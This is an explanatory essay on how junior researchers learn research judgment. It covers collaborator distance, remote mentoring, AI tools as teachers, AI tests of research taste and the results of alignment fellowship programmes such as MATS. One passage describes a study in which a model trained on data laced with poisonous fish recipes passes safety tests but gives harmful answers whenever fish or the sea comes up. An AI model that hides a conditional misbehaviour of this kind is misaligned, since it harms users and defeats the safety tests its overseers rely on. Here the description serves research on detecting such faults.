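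According to Roberto (2024), Van der Wouden and Youn looked for researchers who had worked with somebody from another discipline, and checked whether they later published a paper in that discipline on their own. No coauthor could have supplied the knowledge for a solo paper, so the researcher had presumably acquired it. Van der Wouden and Youn then compared researchers who had worked with a local collaborator with similar researchers whose collaborator was far away.

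Local collaborators learned more often than distant ones. The gap was especially wide in fields such as chemistry and engineering, and wider for people early in their careers. HKU Bulletin's *The Distance between Us* (2023) gives the gap as 57% but doesn't make clear what the percentage is of. It could mean that distant collaborators learned 57% less often than local ones, or that local collaborators learned 57% more often, in which case distant ones learned about 36% less often. Either effect would be much larger than the differences of a few per cent in studies of distance and disruptive papers.

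The measure captures only one kind of learning. If an interpretability researcher writes a paper with an economist and two years later publishes one alone on auction theory, the measure counts it. If the economist instead taught her to distrust results that depend on one choice of sample, and she applied this to every later experiment on language models, the measure would miss it, even though this lesson is closer to research judgment. Single-author papers are also rare in many sciences, so the people who write them may not be typical.

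The comparison also doesn't prove that distance caused the difference. A researcher who already plans to move into chemistry has good reason to look for a chemist on the same campus, while one who only needs a chemical analysis can send the samples anywhere. Van der Wouden says that local and distant collaborations may serve different purposes, and that teams from across the world suit projects where people contribute separate expertise and don't need to learn from each other. Distance also brings differences in language, law and custom, and the chance of learning fell as collaborations crossed more of these boundaries.

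The local advantage has grown steadily since 1975, even though collaboration has become less local. Van der Wouden thinks this is because new knowledge has become more complex, so people need to trust each other before they share it, and trust is harder to build online, but he did not test this. Cheap communication may instead have encouraged people to divide work among distant specialists who don't expect to learn each other's jobs. The local advantage would then grow even if local collaborators learned no more than they used to.

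This trend can be consistent with Chen's finding that working apart no longer put teams at a disadvantage after 2010, because a distributed team can produce papers as original as before while its members learn less from each other. An experienced researcher may not mind learning less, but a trainee may benefit more from the learning than from the paper. This tradeoff also affects more people than it used to. Venturini and colleagues estimate that between 2021 and the end of 2023, distance had less and less influence on which institutions worked together.

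### Supervising a student from another city

Van der Wouden recommends that supervisors and doctoral students work in the same place. Uzzi reached a similar view from his work on prizewinning mentors. In Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, he worried that remote work during the pandemic would harm students' careers, because mentors pass on tacit knowledge best face to face. Both are reasonable opinions from people who know the data, but neither study tested them. Van der Wouden's study covered coauthors of all kinds, and Uzzi's compared mentors by quality, not by distance.

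The pandemic is a poor test of remote supervision, as it is of remote collaboration, because doctoral students lost laboratories, conferences and fieldwork as well as in-person meetings. Mathematics or machine learning students would be a fairer test than biology students because they could keep working on a laptop.

Supervisors who change university might provide a better test. Some of their students move with them, and others stay behind and continue by video call. If those who stay do as well as those who move, the relationship works at a distance. Students in the same department whose supervisors did not leave would serve as a baseline. Researchers would have to compare the students' earlier work, because supervisors might invite only the best to move. They would also need to separate first-year students from those about to finish, because a student who has spent three years absorbing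 a supervisor's judgment may need only comments on drafts, while a beginner doesn't yet know what to ask.

### A working relationship or a nearby desk

In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger suggests a way to reconcile his two results. The local department matters a great deal to doctoral students because they do not yet have a network outside their university. Professors already have one, so they depend on their coauthors and hardly at all on colleagues in their department.

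That is plausible, but both results could also hold even if beginners need people nearby no more than experts do. When Göttingen expelled ten mathematicians, many students lost their supervisor, the person they worked with most closely, while the professors who stayed usually lost colleagues they had not written with. The students' loss may therefore resemble the loss of a coauthor. To show that beginners need people nearby, one would have to check whether students also suffered when they kept their supervisor and lost only other professors.

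*At the Origins of Learning* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2017) gives some support to both explanations. It studied research teams in a Swiss funding programme and found that people were more likely to learn from teammates if they belonged to an established collaboration, and that members with little experience were more likely to learn from experienced ones. People learned most from colleagues whose knowledge was neither too close to their own nor too far from it. This suggests that a newcomer gains from an ongoing relationship with someone more experienced in a related area, but it does not show whether the two need to work in the same place.

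The studies of expulsions and deaths provide good evidence that researchers produce less after losing someone they work with, but little evidence that established scientists produce less after losing a neighbour. Neighbours may still influence what people think about, as Duede and colleagues found, without changing how much they publish. The Jussieu and Harvard studies add experimental or near-experimental evidence that being in the same place helps people start working together. The idea that beginners learn research judgment better from a nearby mentor remains an inference. The larger gap that van der Wouden and Youn found among people early in their careers supports it, as does the finding that engineers received more comments when they sat with their team. However, neither study measured judgment or followed people with an assigned mentor.

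An alignment trainee may have to choose between an excellent mentor in another country and an ordinary one in the same office. If the figures on distant coauthors also apply to mentors, a distant mentor passes on 43% to 64% as much as a nearby one, and would have to be about 1.6 to 2.3 times as useful to be the better choice. The real threshold is probably lower, because a mentor means to teach and many distant coauthors never did. The trainee might also avoid the choice by spending the first months near the excellent mentor and then continuing by video call. None of these studies randomly assigned people to such an arrangement, but it fits the evidence that relationships are harder to start at a distance than to keep.

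## AI systems as teachers and as substitutes for junior work

A trainee who has no excellent mentor, nearby or remote, can ask an AI system. It is available at any hour and in any city, and if it has learned from experts' work, it may pass on practices that none of them wrote down. But it can also do the small tasks that beginners used to learn by doing, with senior colleagues commenting on their work. The best evidence that AI can teach people a job comes from customer support, and the best evidence that it can hinder learning comes from programming.

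### Copying the best customer-support workers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. An AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers, who tended, for example, to ask more questions before offering a solution. The tool could copy such a habit even if nobody had noticed it, so it could pass on some of what Collins called unrecognised knowledge.

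Only two people could train staff to use the tool, and the budget was limited, so workers on the same team got it at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these workers using difference-in-differences. The tool raised the number of problems a worker resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing measurable and the quality of their chats fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

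To check whether workers had learned from the tool or were only copying its suggestions, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at chats during technical failures, when the tool suggested nothing. Workers still finished these chats 15–25% faster than before they first had the tool. The improvement appeared in workers who had used it for three months, but hardly at all in those who had used it for only one. Workers who had ignored most of the suggestions showed no improvement.

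The size of this effect is doubtful. When the tool was working, chats were only 10–15% shorter than before, and it's unlikely that people worked faster without help than with it. The tool rarely failed, so chance or an unusual mix of questions may have inflated the figure. There was also no record of whether these chats solved the customer's problem. The effect grew with time and use, which is better evidence that people had learned something.

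An AI system has much less to learn from in alignment research. The study covers three million chats, and the company soon knew whether most problems had been solved. Silva and Oduro counted about 1,300 safety papers in 2025, but few describe failed projects, and nobody can tell for each paper whether it made AI safer. A lab could record how its best people debug training runs, but it has no comparable record of which research problems were good or bad choices.

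The workers also had little other teaching. Managers coached each worker once a week, and often just told them to improve a number such as their average chat time. An alignment trainee with an attentive mentor probably has less to gain from such a tool.

### Learning to program with help that can do the whole task

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI assistance affects learning when the AI can do the whole task. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

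The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Anthropic, which published the study, also describes how the researchers watched screen recordings and sorted participants by how they used the assistant:

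| Way of using the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

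The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the engineers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The people who scored 86% worked in nearly the same way as those who scored 39%, but also asked about the code afterwards.

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able, so telling everyone to ask questions might not raise scores to 69%. Random assignment supports only the overall fall of 17 points, which Shen and Tamkin measured minutes after the task. They compared AI help with no help, so the experiment does not show whether a human colleague would have been a better teacher.

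Engineers without AI made more errors and had to fix them, which probably explains why they did better on the debugging questions. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this kind of effort "productive struggle" and argues that people need it to develop judgment. The customer-support workers with AI also struggled less, but they still had to hold the conversation and saw how the customer reacted to each suggestion, whereas an engineer who pastes in working code sees only that it works.

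### Who pays for training when AI does the junior work

The simple work that beginners do often funds their training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. That income covers the cost of teaching someone who may later leave for a rival. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses its reason to hire the beginner.

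Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI raises the amount a trainee must know to be more useful than AI alone, and it may also raise the amount a fully trained person can produce with AI. In the revised version, if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI.

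Suppose a novice who barely outperforms AI produces work worth $40 an hour, and a trained person using AI produces $160. The ratio is 4, so training is safe. If AI then improves and these figures rise to $80 and $200, the trained person produces more than before, but the ratio falls to 2.5 and training is no longer guaranteed to be safe. The trained person would have to produce about $217 an hour to preserve that guarantee.

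A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. A trainee can leave at any time and earn what their knowledge is worth, so the employer has to keep promising to teach them more. If people discount future income at 20% a year, the trainee's knowledge must grow at the same rate. Longer training gives the employer more years of cheap work, but the trainee has to start with less knowledge and so produces less. The most profitable length is 1/0.2, or five years, during which knowledge grows by a factor of *e*. If AI does so much that the employer can only teach enough to raise the trainee's knowledge by a factor of 1.5, training lasts about two years, and the employer has much less time to recover its costs.

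Training can also get worse even if the number of trainees doesn't fall. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) assumes that people acquire tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert, and that they end up exactly as skilled as that expert. In this model, the best experts each train several people, so good practices spread. In the long run, output is multiplied by *n*^θ each generation, where *n* is the number of trainees per expert and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

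If *n* is 4 and θ is 0.5, output doubles each generation. If AI takes over half of the trainees' tasks, each expert needs only two trainees instead of four. The same number of trainees are then spread over twice as many experts, so they learn from the best half instead of the best quarter. Output rises at first because AI does the tasks better, but then grows by only 41% per generation.

Automation could also give an expert enough time to run two projects with two trainees each, which would restore the original growth. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, since junior workers have done relatively badly in the occupations that AI affects most. But that evidence is about jobs, and nobody has yet tracked which experts the displaced beginners end up learning from.

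In alignment, funders could pay for training that employers would not, but they would find it harder to replace a mentor's reason to take part. A mentor who used to get four months of useful experiments in return for weekly meetings may take fewer fellows if agents can now run those experiments. Ide's model is a reason to look at which mentors withdraw as well as how many places remain.

### Directing agents before learning to do the work

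AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives an example of the work this changes. A team studying how to split neural networks into simpler parts spent most of its time running a method on small models with many different settings, looking at the graphs and trying to work out what was going wrong. The writer expected better tools to speed up the research by three to five times.

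Trainees who would once have spent months running such experiments can now start by directing agents that run them. They have to decide early which experiments are worth running and whether to believe a summary, without first having seen hundreds of graphs go wrong. Shen and Tamkin's result is worrying because people who relied on AI were weakest at finding errors, and finding an agent's errors is now a larger part of the job.

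Agents could also speed up learning. With five agents, a trainee who used to run one experiment a night could see five times as many results, and writing down a prediction for each would give them far more practice than earlier newcomers had. But the trainee may get less practice than before if an agent chooses the experiments, reads the results and writes them up. More experiments also won't help much with learning to choose problems, because feedback on those choices is still slow.

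AI agents may reduce the feedback trainees get from colleagues, and distance has little to do with it. The engineers studied by Emanuel and colleagues learned from comments on code they had written. If one agent writes the code and another reviews it, a senior colleague has no reason to look at it, even from the next desk. A lab could preserve a chance for feedback by having trainees explain to a senior colleague why they trust an agent's result, which works as well over a call as in person.

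Working with agents makes it easier to see how a senior researcher checks a suspicious result. Researchers used to do this mostly in their heads, but now they type many of the checks as instructions to an agent. A trainee in another city could read those instructions, including the ones for checks that found nothing, but would still miss what made the researcher suspicious.

### Tests of whether models have research judgment

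An AI mentor would be more useful if it could also recommend which experiments to run. Baig and colleagues tested this using the researchers' scores from their study of disagreement among safety researchers, discussed earlier. They took 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one of the two, and asked AI models to pick the preferred one. Other experienced researchers agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Random guessing would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of such tests, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing.

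Fable 5 scored 48% with little time to reason and 60% with the most, so its judgment may improve with more computing power. Models also made some fairly simple errors, such as giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' choices, the models often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, much as a trainee might learn a mentor's preferences instead of better judgment.

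The test measures agreement with ten researchers' tastes, and those researchers could be wrong. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* (2026), by Dani Roytburg and a coauthor, instead compares models' proposals with the experiments researchers went on to run. The pair took four recent alignment papers, hid everything except the main finding, and asked seven models to propose the missing follow-up experiments. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged whether each proposal matched a real experiment. It may have favoured its own proposals, but they did not score especially high. The table shows the results when each model could make 64 proposals.

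| Paper | Hidden experiments | Found by at least one model | Average for GPT-5.5 | Average for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 10 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The choice of paper mattered more than the choice of model. *Conditional Misalignment* trained a model on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. The model passed the usual safety tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. The models being tested proposed the obvious next steps, such as changing the proportion of bad recipes. None proposed testing whether the same problem affects inoculation prompting, a safety technique that tells a model to behave badly during training so that it behaves well without the instruction. Five of the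 seven hidden experiments tested this. Even when Roytburg revealed one of the five, the models rarely found another.

Sixty-four proposals are too many for a trainee to try, so shorter lists matter more in practice. Several models needed only four proposals to match about three real experiments from *Prefill Awareness*, which tests whether models notice words that someone else has put into their answers. With four proposals for *Conditional Misalignment*, the best average was one match.

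A proposal that matches nothing in the paper may still be good. Roytburg thought many of the unmatched ideas were reasonable, about what one would expect from a MATS scholar. Four papers are also a small sample, and a commenter suspected that better prompting would have improved the models' results. The commenter also pointed out that the post wrongly said two models had memorised a paper published after their training data ended. Roytburg corrected this, and neither of them thought memorisation explained the results.

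Labs have released stronger models since both tests, so the scores probably already understate what current models can do. Models did better at listing the checks that a finding obviously needs than at seeing that it bears on a different problem or choosing between two plausible projects, and this pattern may last longer than the scores. Baig and colleagues cite other tests that score models against citations or the results of later experiments. Experimental results provide clear answers to learn from, so models may learn to forecast them sooner than they learn which research matters.

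### What an AI mentor can do from anywhere

For a remote trainee, AI could replace much of the quick help that office workers get from colleagues at neighbouring desks. It can explain an error message, look for bugs and suggest a control experiment without a wait for a reply. A newcomer reluctant to bother a senior researcher may also find it easier to ask a machine. This should reduce the disadvantage of working remotely, especially on tasks with clear feedback, although no study in alignment has measured the effect.

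AI is a weaker substitute for a mentor's advice on what to work on. On Baig's test, Fable 5 scored 10 percentage points above chance, compared with 27 for experienced researchers. An AI model also can't vouch for a trainee to an employer from personal experience, and a trainee who asks it everything may meet fewer people. Trainees could sensibly use AI for routine checks before a call with a mentor, so that the call can be about whether the project is worth doing.

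Human mentors have different preferences, so their trainees make different mistakes. If thousands of newcomers instead ask the same model which ideas are promising, its biases will affect them all. The customer-support study found some signs of convergence, as less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones. Even top performers followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, which could leave fewer original solutions for training later versions. Alignment trainees may also be taking advice from the kind of system whose honesty they are trying to test.

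Roytburg's procedure might be more useful for training people than for ranking models. An AI system could show a trainee a new paper with the follow-up experiments hidden, ask them to propose their own, and then reveal which ones the researchers ran. The trainee could do this every week from any city, and bring to their mentor only the experiments they didn't think of.

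## How alignment training programmes are built and what their results show

Training programmes offer both a mentor and an office, so most newcomers do not have to find them separately. MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, has published unusually detailed accounts of how its fellows work and what they do afterwards. It counts 631 participants since late 2021, most of whom spent at least part of the programme in a shared office. Only one of its published results seems to compare fellows who used the office with remote ones, and it concerns how many people they got to know.

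### Twelve weeks at MATS

About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 MATS places in summer 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis for planning the next cohort. An AI model screened out applicants who clearly fell short. Remaining applicants who wanted to do experimental work then got a score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and the top 600 or so could apply to particular mentors. Mentors ranked their own applicants, so most fellows arrived with a mentor who had chosen them.

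One large group of mentors, from Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere, matches fellows to projects after the fellows arrive. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project becomes its main mentor. Fellows therefore get a few days' practice at choosing a problem.

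MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with a mentor. Abram Demski by default meets each fellow alone for an hour and holds a two-hour group meeting. A mentor who works on AI control offers one hour a week, encourages daily written updates and usually answers questions within two days. Fellows at ARC work in its Berkeley office and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

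The fellows at ARC are near the people they learn from. Other fellows share an office with their peers but meet their mentor by video, so an in-person programme can include remote mentoring. Time with a mentor is also limited. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or 20 hours over the ten-week programme.

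Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them plan and overcome obstacles. Ethan Perez tried this in autumn 2023. The manager asked each of Perez's fellows how the project was going and what was slowing it down, then wrote him a summary. Fellows may be more open with a manager than with a mentor, whose opinion affects whether they can stay on.

The summaries should be most useful to mentors in other cities, who can't see when somebody is stuck. But managers can only pass on what they recognise as important, and a manager who doesn't know what a suspicious graph looks like is unlikely to mention one. Of the mentors who had a research manager in winter 2023–24, 40% suggested that theirs could have more research experience.

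Fellows share an office, meals and housing, and MATS organises seminars, short weekly talks and social events. For winter 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel, so people without savings can afford to move. Living together may also help people start organisations. In a testimonial that MATS publishes, Marius Hobbhahn writes that Apollo Research, which he runs, almost certainly would not exist without the programme. Founders need to know and trust each other, and at MATS he could see how other people worked before committing to anything.

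Halfway through, each fellow writes a research plan. In winter 2023–24, former fellows marked the plans out of 100, with 20 points for describing a danger from AI, 40 for explaining how the research would reduce it, and 40 for the planned work. Fellows had to defend their choice of problem to someone other than their mentor, which is useful if they have absorbed the mentor's preferences. They could do this from anywhere. The programme ends with a symposium. In March 2026, all 87 fellows contributed to a poster session, and several teams gave talks (MATS, 2026).

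Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding and mentoring. About three-quarters continue, and MATS estimates that extensions account for about 60% of the time people spend in the programme. Admission to the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and on reviewers who read the fellow's work without knowing whose it is. Fellows can spend the extension in Berkeley, in London or at home, so they can get to know people in person for three months and then continue the same projects remotely. The evidence on collaboration favours this order.

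### From a partly online programme to two offices

The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors. It ran for five weeks online and then eight weeks in Berkeley. In summer 2023, fellows still began with a remote training phase, in which they took the course Alignment 201.

MATS dropped that course before the winter of 2023–24 because of time constraints and feedback from fellows, and replaced it with weekly discussions of AI safety strategy during the in-person phase. The discussions were not obviously better, since 57% of fellows would have preferred fewer of them. The change is therefore little evidence of whether people learn background material better in person.

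Neel Nanda kept an online phase for his own fellows. For about three weeks, 30 trainees watched him do research live, brainstormed open problems, discussed papers and programmed in pairs. They then spent two weeks on a small research project, also in pairs. Ten went on to Berkeley, chosen mainly for their work on that project. One trainee from an earlier round said it had made him more confident in his intuitions and also more sceptical.

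Nanda taught by demonstrating his work remotely. The trainees could see how he worked, but he could not watch all 30 people on a call do their own work, so he would probably miss many of the mistakes they did not think to mention. Working in pairs partly makes up for this, though the partner is also a beginner.

In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. The summer programme ran for 12 weeks and the autumn one for 10. The winter 2027 programme runs for 12 weeks again, from 19 January to 10 April. Most fellows work in Berkeley, and some choose London to be near their mentor or to avoid moving to the United States.

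MATS decides on remote places case by case. For summer 2026, it said the decision depended mainly on the mentor, and that many mentors were open to remote work, especially for people with family or other obligations. For winter 2027, it is willing to consider letting exceptional candidates participate remotely. Remote fellows may therefore be stronger than average, but they may also have less time, so a simple comparison with fellows in the office could make remote work look better or worse than it is.

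### What fellows gained, by their own account

Rocket and colleagues surveyed the winter 2023–24 cohort, in which 20 mentors supervised 63 fellows. About 38% of fellows said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme, and about 31% chose their peers. A remote fellow can keep the same mentor but would find it much harder to get to know sixty other fellows, so these answers suggest that remote fellows may lose more from having less contact with peers than from working with their mentor remotely.

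*Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, reports how people thought MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from the mentor (21). The last three help people get jobs whether or not their judgment has improved. A mentor can write a reference from another city, but connections are harder to make remotely.

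The winter survey also asked fellows to rate their own research taste out of 10, before and after the programme. A 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but might not find a better direction, and an 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions alone. Ratings rose by 1.35 points on average, compared with 1.93 for knowledge of the field and 1.53 for technical skill.

That is a plausible gain for ten weeks, but people who have just finished a demanding programme may want to believe it worked. The ratings could also understate what fellows learned. Some rated themselves lower on some measures at the end, and Rocket and colleagues suggest they may have realised how little they had known at the start.

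Only the results on contacts are broken down by location. By the end, the median fellow knew five more professionals they could ask for advice and five more people they could plausibly work with. Remote fellows reported smaller increases, but Rocket and colleagues do not give the figures. They take the difference as a sign that networking events helped. It could equally come from in-person fellows sharing a house and an office, because the counts included other fellows.

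Only five of the 63 fellows were fully remote, too few for a useful comparison of research taste. If individual changes in the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the five remote fellows and the other 58 would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, slightly more than the cohort's average gain.

Comments from the survey show how much remote mentoring can vary. One fellow, who described the mentoring as remote, met with their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end and got almost no help with the project by chat. Another, whose mentor was present only "virtually", called the conversations a huge benefit. A programme could prevent some of the first fellow's trouble by asking mentors to commit to a minimum number of hours.

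### An extension split between cities

The 2024 extension comes closer to comparing locations. Of its 36 fellows, about 16 worked in London, four in Berkeley and 16 remotely. According to MATS, around 75% published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. Five months afterwards, 61% of the 18 fellows who answered a follow-up survey were working full-time on AI safety, and three had no job.

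MATS does not divide these results by location. Most of the 16 people who answered the final survey had been in London, so the remote fellows' experience is largely missing from it. Even a breakdown would not show whether working remotely affected the results, because fellows chose where to work. Many of the remote fellows gave visas or personal circumstances as the reason, and either could affect their careers wherever they worked. For instance, someone who cannot get an American visa has fewer safety jobs to apply for.

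Fellows assigned to an office didn't always go there. In London, 58% used theirs regularly, 25% less often and 17% hardly at all, although all had signed up for it. If many people in the London group worked from home, comparing them with the remote group would understate the effect of going to the office.

Some extension fellows felt isolated or missed the energy of the main programme, and former fellows advised anyone working remotely to at least visit London or Berkeley. Some new fellows also lost time for a reason that had little to do with distance. They set out to extend earlier fellows' work without knowing whom to ask, and an early introduction could have saved them several weeks. A research manager with a good list of past projects could help all fellows find the right person sooner.

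### Jobs, papers and what would have happened anyway

MATS's latest figures show that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Earlier in 2026, it reported 80% for alumni who had finished before 2025. The fall need not mean that the programme got worse, because the newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job. A harder job market could also have contributed, and the totals can't separate these two explanations. MATS also counts more than 220 papers with over 19,000 citations.

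Ryan Kidd, who helps to lead MATS, has argued that such results should be compared with a realistic alternative. For MATS, he uses a world where junior researchers get a grant, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He also says an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better than an internal one.

The fellows' expectations fit this. In the winter survey, 24% said they would otherwise have done alignment research without a mentor, and only 13% expected to do it with one. We can therefore use most alumni's success to compare having a mentor, an income and an office with having few or none of them, but not to judge how the same people would have done with the same mentor from home.

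An earlier survey asked alumni directly about MATS's effect. For 78% of respondents, a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it.

MATS combined the two answers, so fewer than 78% thought it probable. Only 72 alumni of the first four programmes (46%) replied, and those who had done well were probably more likely to reply.

### Programmes that make other choices

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is designed to be remote. In spring 2026, it offered more than 130 three-month projects, most of which required 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentors could give between 2 and 10 hours a week. The previous round ended with an online event for more than 90 projects, announced in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13* (Topaz, Baron and Covarrubias, 2025).

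The table compares these two programmes with five others. The last five rows give each programme's usual format in 2025, though details change between cohorts.

| Programme | Length | Place | Contact with mentors or teachers | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks full-time, then 6–12 months for most | Berkeley or London; remote by exception | At least 1 hour a week, plus a research manager | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security |
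| SPAR | 3 months part-time | Remote | Mentors give 2–10 hours a week | Papers at major conferences; some job offers |
| AI Safety Camp | About 3 months part-time | Mostly online | Meetings with the person who proposed the project | Team projects, some published |
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks full-time | London | Teaching assistants in the room | Engineering skills and a final project |
| LASR Labs | About 13 weeks full-time | London | One supervisor for a small team | Usually a paper from each team |
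| Anthropic Fellows | About 4 months full-time | Berkeley, London or remote in some countries | Regular meetings with Anthropic researchers | Papers; Anthropic hires some fellows |
| Astra | 3–6 months full-time | Berkeley | Mentors from several organisations | Research projects; some safety jobs |

Remote programmes can take many more people. Kairos, which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 participants in a single round, about four times as many as MATS had in summer 2026. Kairos traced around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. That count comes from a quick review and includes people from programmes other than SPAR, so it can't be used to calculate SPAR's success rate.

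Comparing SPAR's results with those of MATS would also provide little evidence about the effect of distance. A SPAR participant spends between about 65 and 250 hours on a project, while a MATS fellow spends about 480 in 12 weeks and often continues for months. SPAR also accepts people with no research experience. Some people do SPAR first and MATS later, and both programmes can then count the same job as a success.

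ARENA teaches the engineering skills that alignment researchers use, and its exercises are free online. Much of this knowledge is already codified, so participants gain mostly quick help and company from being in London. People who work through the exercises alone could serve as a comparison group, although those who finish without a deadline are probably unusually determined.

At LASR Labs, three or four people work on the same project in the same office. This is closer to the engineering teams that Emanuel and colleagues studied than to most of MATS, where fellows often have separate projects. People who sit together have a good reason to read each other's code if they will coauthor a paper. If colocation improves everyday feedback among trainees, the effect should be easier to find at LASR Labs.

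The Anthropic Fellows programme and Astra connect trainees to people who may later hire them. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, runs Astra. High hiring rates from such programmes would be hard to interpret, because an employer can use a fellowship as a long interview and hire the people it liked best, even if they had learned nothing.

### Why jobs and papers are weak evidence of judgment

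MATS accepted about 5% of applicants in summer 2026, and many of those accepted would have done well anywhere. Comparing people with similar applications may not fully correct for this, because *MATS fellow selection* found that application data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. A coding test helped to predict who got in but not how mentors rated them.

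Part of the reason is that mentors rated only admitted participants, who were already similar. The ratings are also noisy. Still, controlling for applications would leave much of the selection problem.

Mentors' ratings of fellows do not isolate judgment. Mentors score domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor explains 60–69% of the variation, because mentors who score a fellow highly on one usually score that fellow highly on the others. Research taste is not one of the four. Mentors rated it in winter 2023–24, at 7.2 out of 10 on average, but only once, so it is unknown whether it improved.

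Many mentors propose the project or shape it heavily, so a good choice of problem in a fellow's paper may reflect the mentor's judgment more than the fellow's. Arthur Conmy, one of the 2026 mentors, says he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to carry one out quickly. His fellows could publish excellent work without choosing its direction.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Some wanted every mentor to complete a standard evaluation of research taste and independence. That would help with hiring, and it would be more useful for research if mentors also completed the same form at the start.

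Averages may also miss the most important effects. Discussing an earlier cohort, MATS thought it plausible that one to five people accounted for most of the impact. If sharing an office occasionally leads to a new organisation or research agenda but does little for most fellows, a survey of typical fellows would barely show the benefit.

### A fairer test of remote places

The clearest test would randomly assign willing fellows to work in the office or remotely, with the same mentors and the same number of hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, it would need about 63 people in each group, or 126 in total, which is roughly the whole summer 2026 cohort. A difference that size would move an average fellow to about the 69th percentile. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 250 people in each group.

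Few fellows would agree to be randomly assigned a location for the whole programme. It would be more practical to start with the extension, when many people already work remotely. MATS could hold a lottery for funded visits to the mentor's office, say two weeks every two months. If three-quarters of 120 fellows continued and 45% of those were remote, as in 2024, each cohort would supply about 40 people, and three cohorts would nearly reach the first target.

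This would measure the value of visits for people who had already met, so it would not show whether a newcomer can start remotely. To test that, MATS could offer a few extra remote places by lottery to people on its waiting list, which had about 63 people in summer 2026. Mentors may have time for the extra fellows, since 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows for winter 2024–25, when MATS expected to have only 80 places. The lottery would show whether a remote place is better than none, which matters to people who cannot move.

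In both cases, researchers should compare people by the place they were offered, even if some hardly used it. Otherwise the most sociable fellows would end up in the office group, and selection would again bias the comparison. Fellows on the same project should also get the same arrangement, because one remote member can change how a whole team works.

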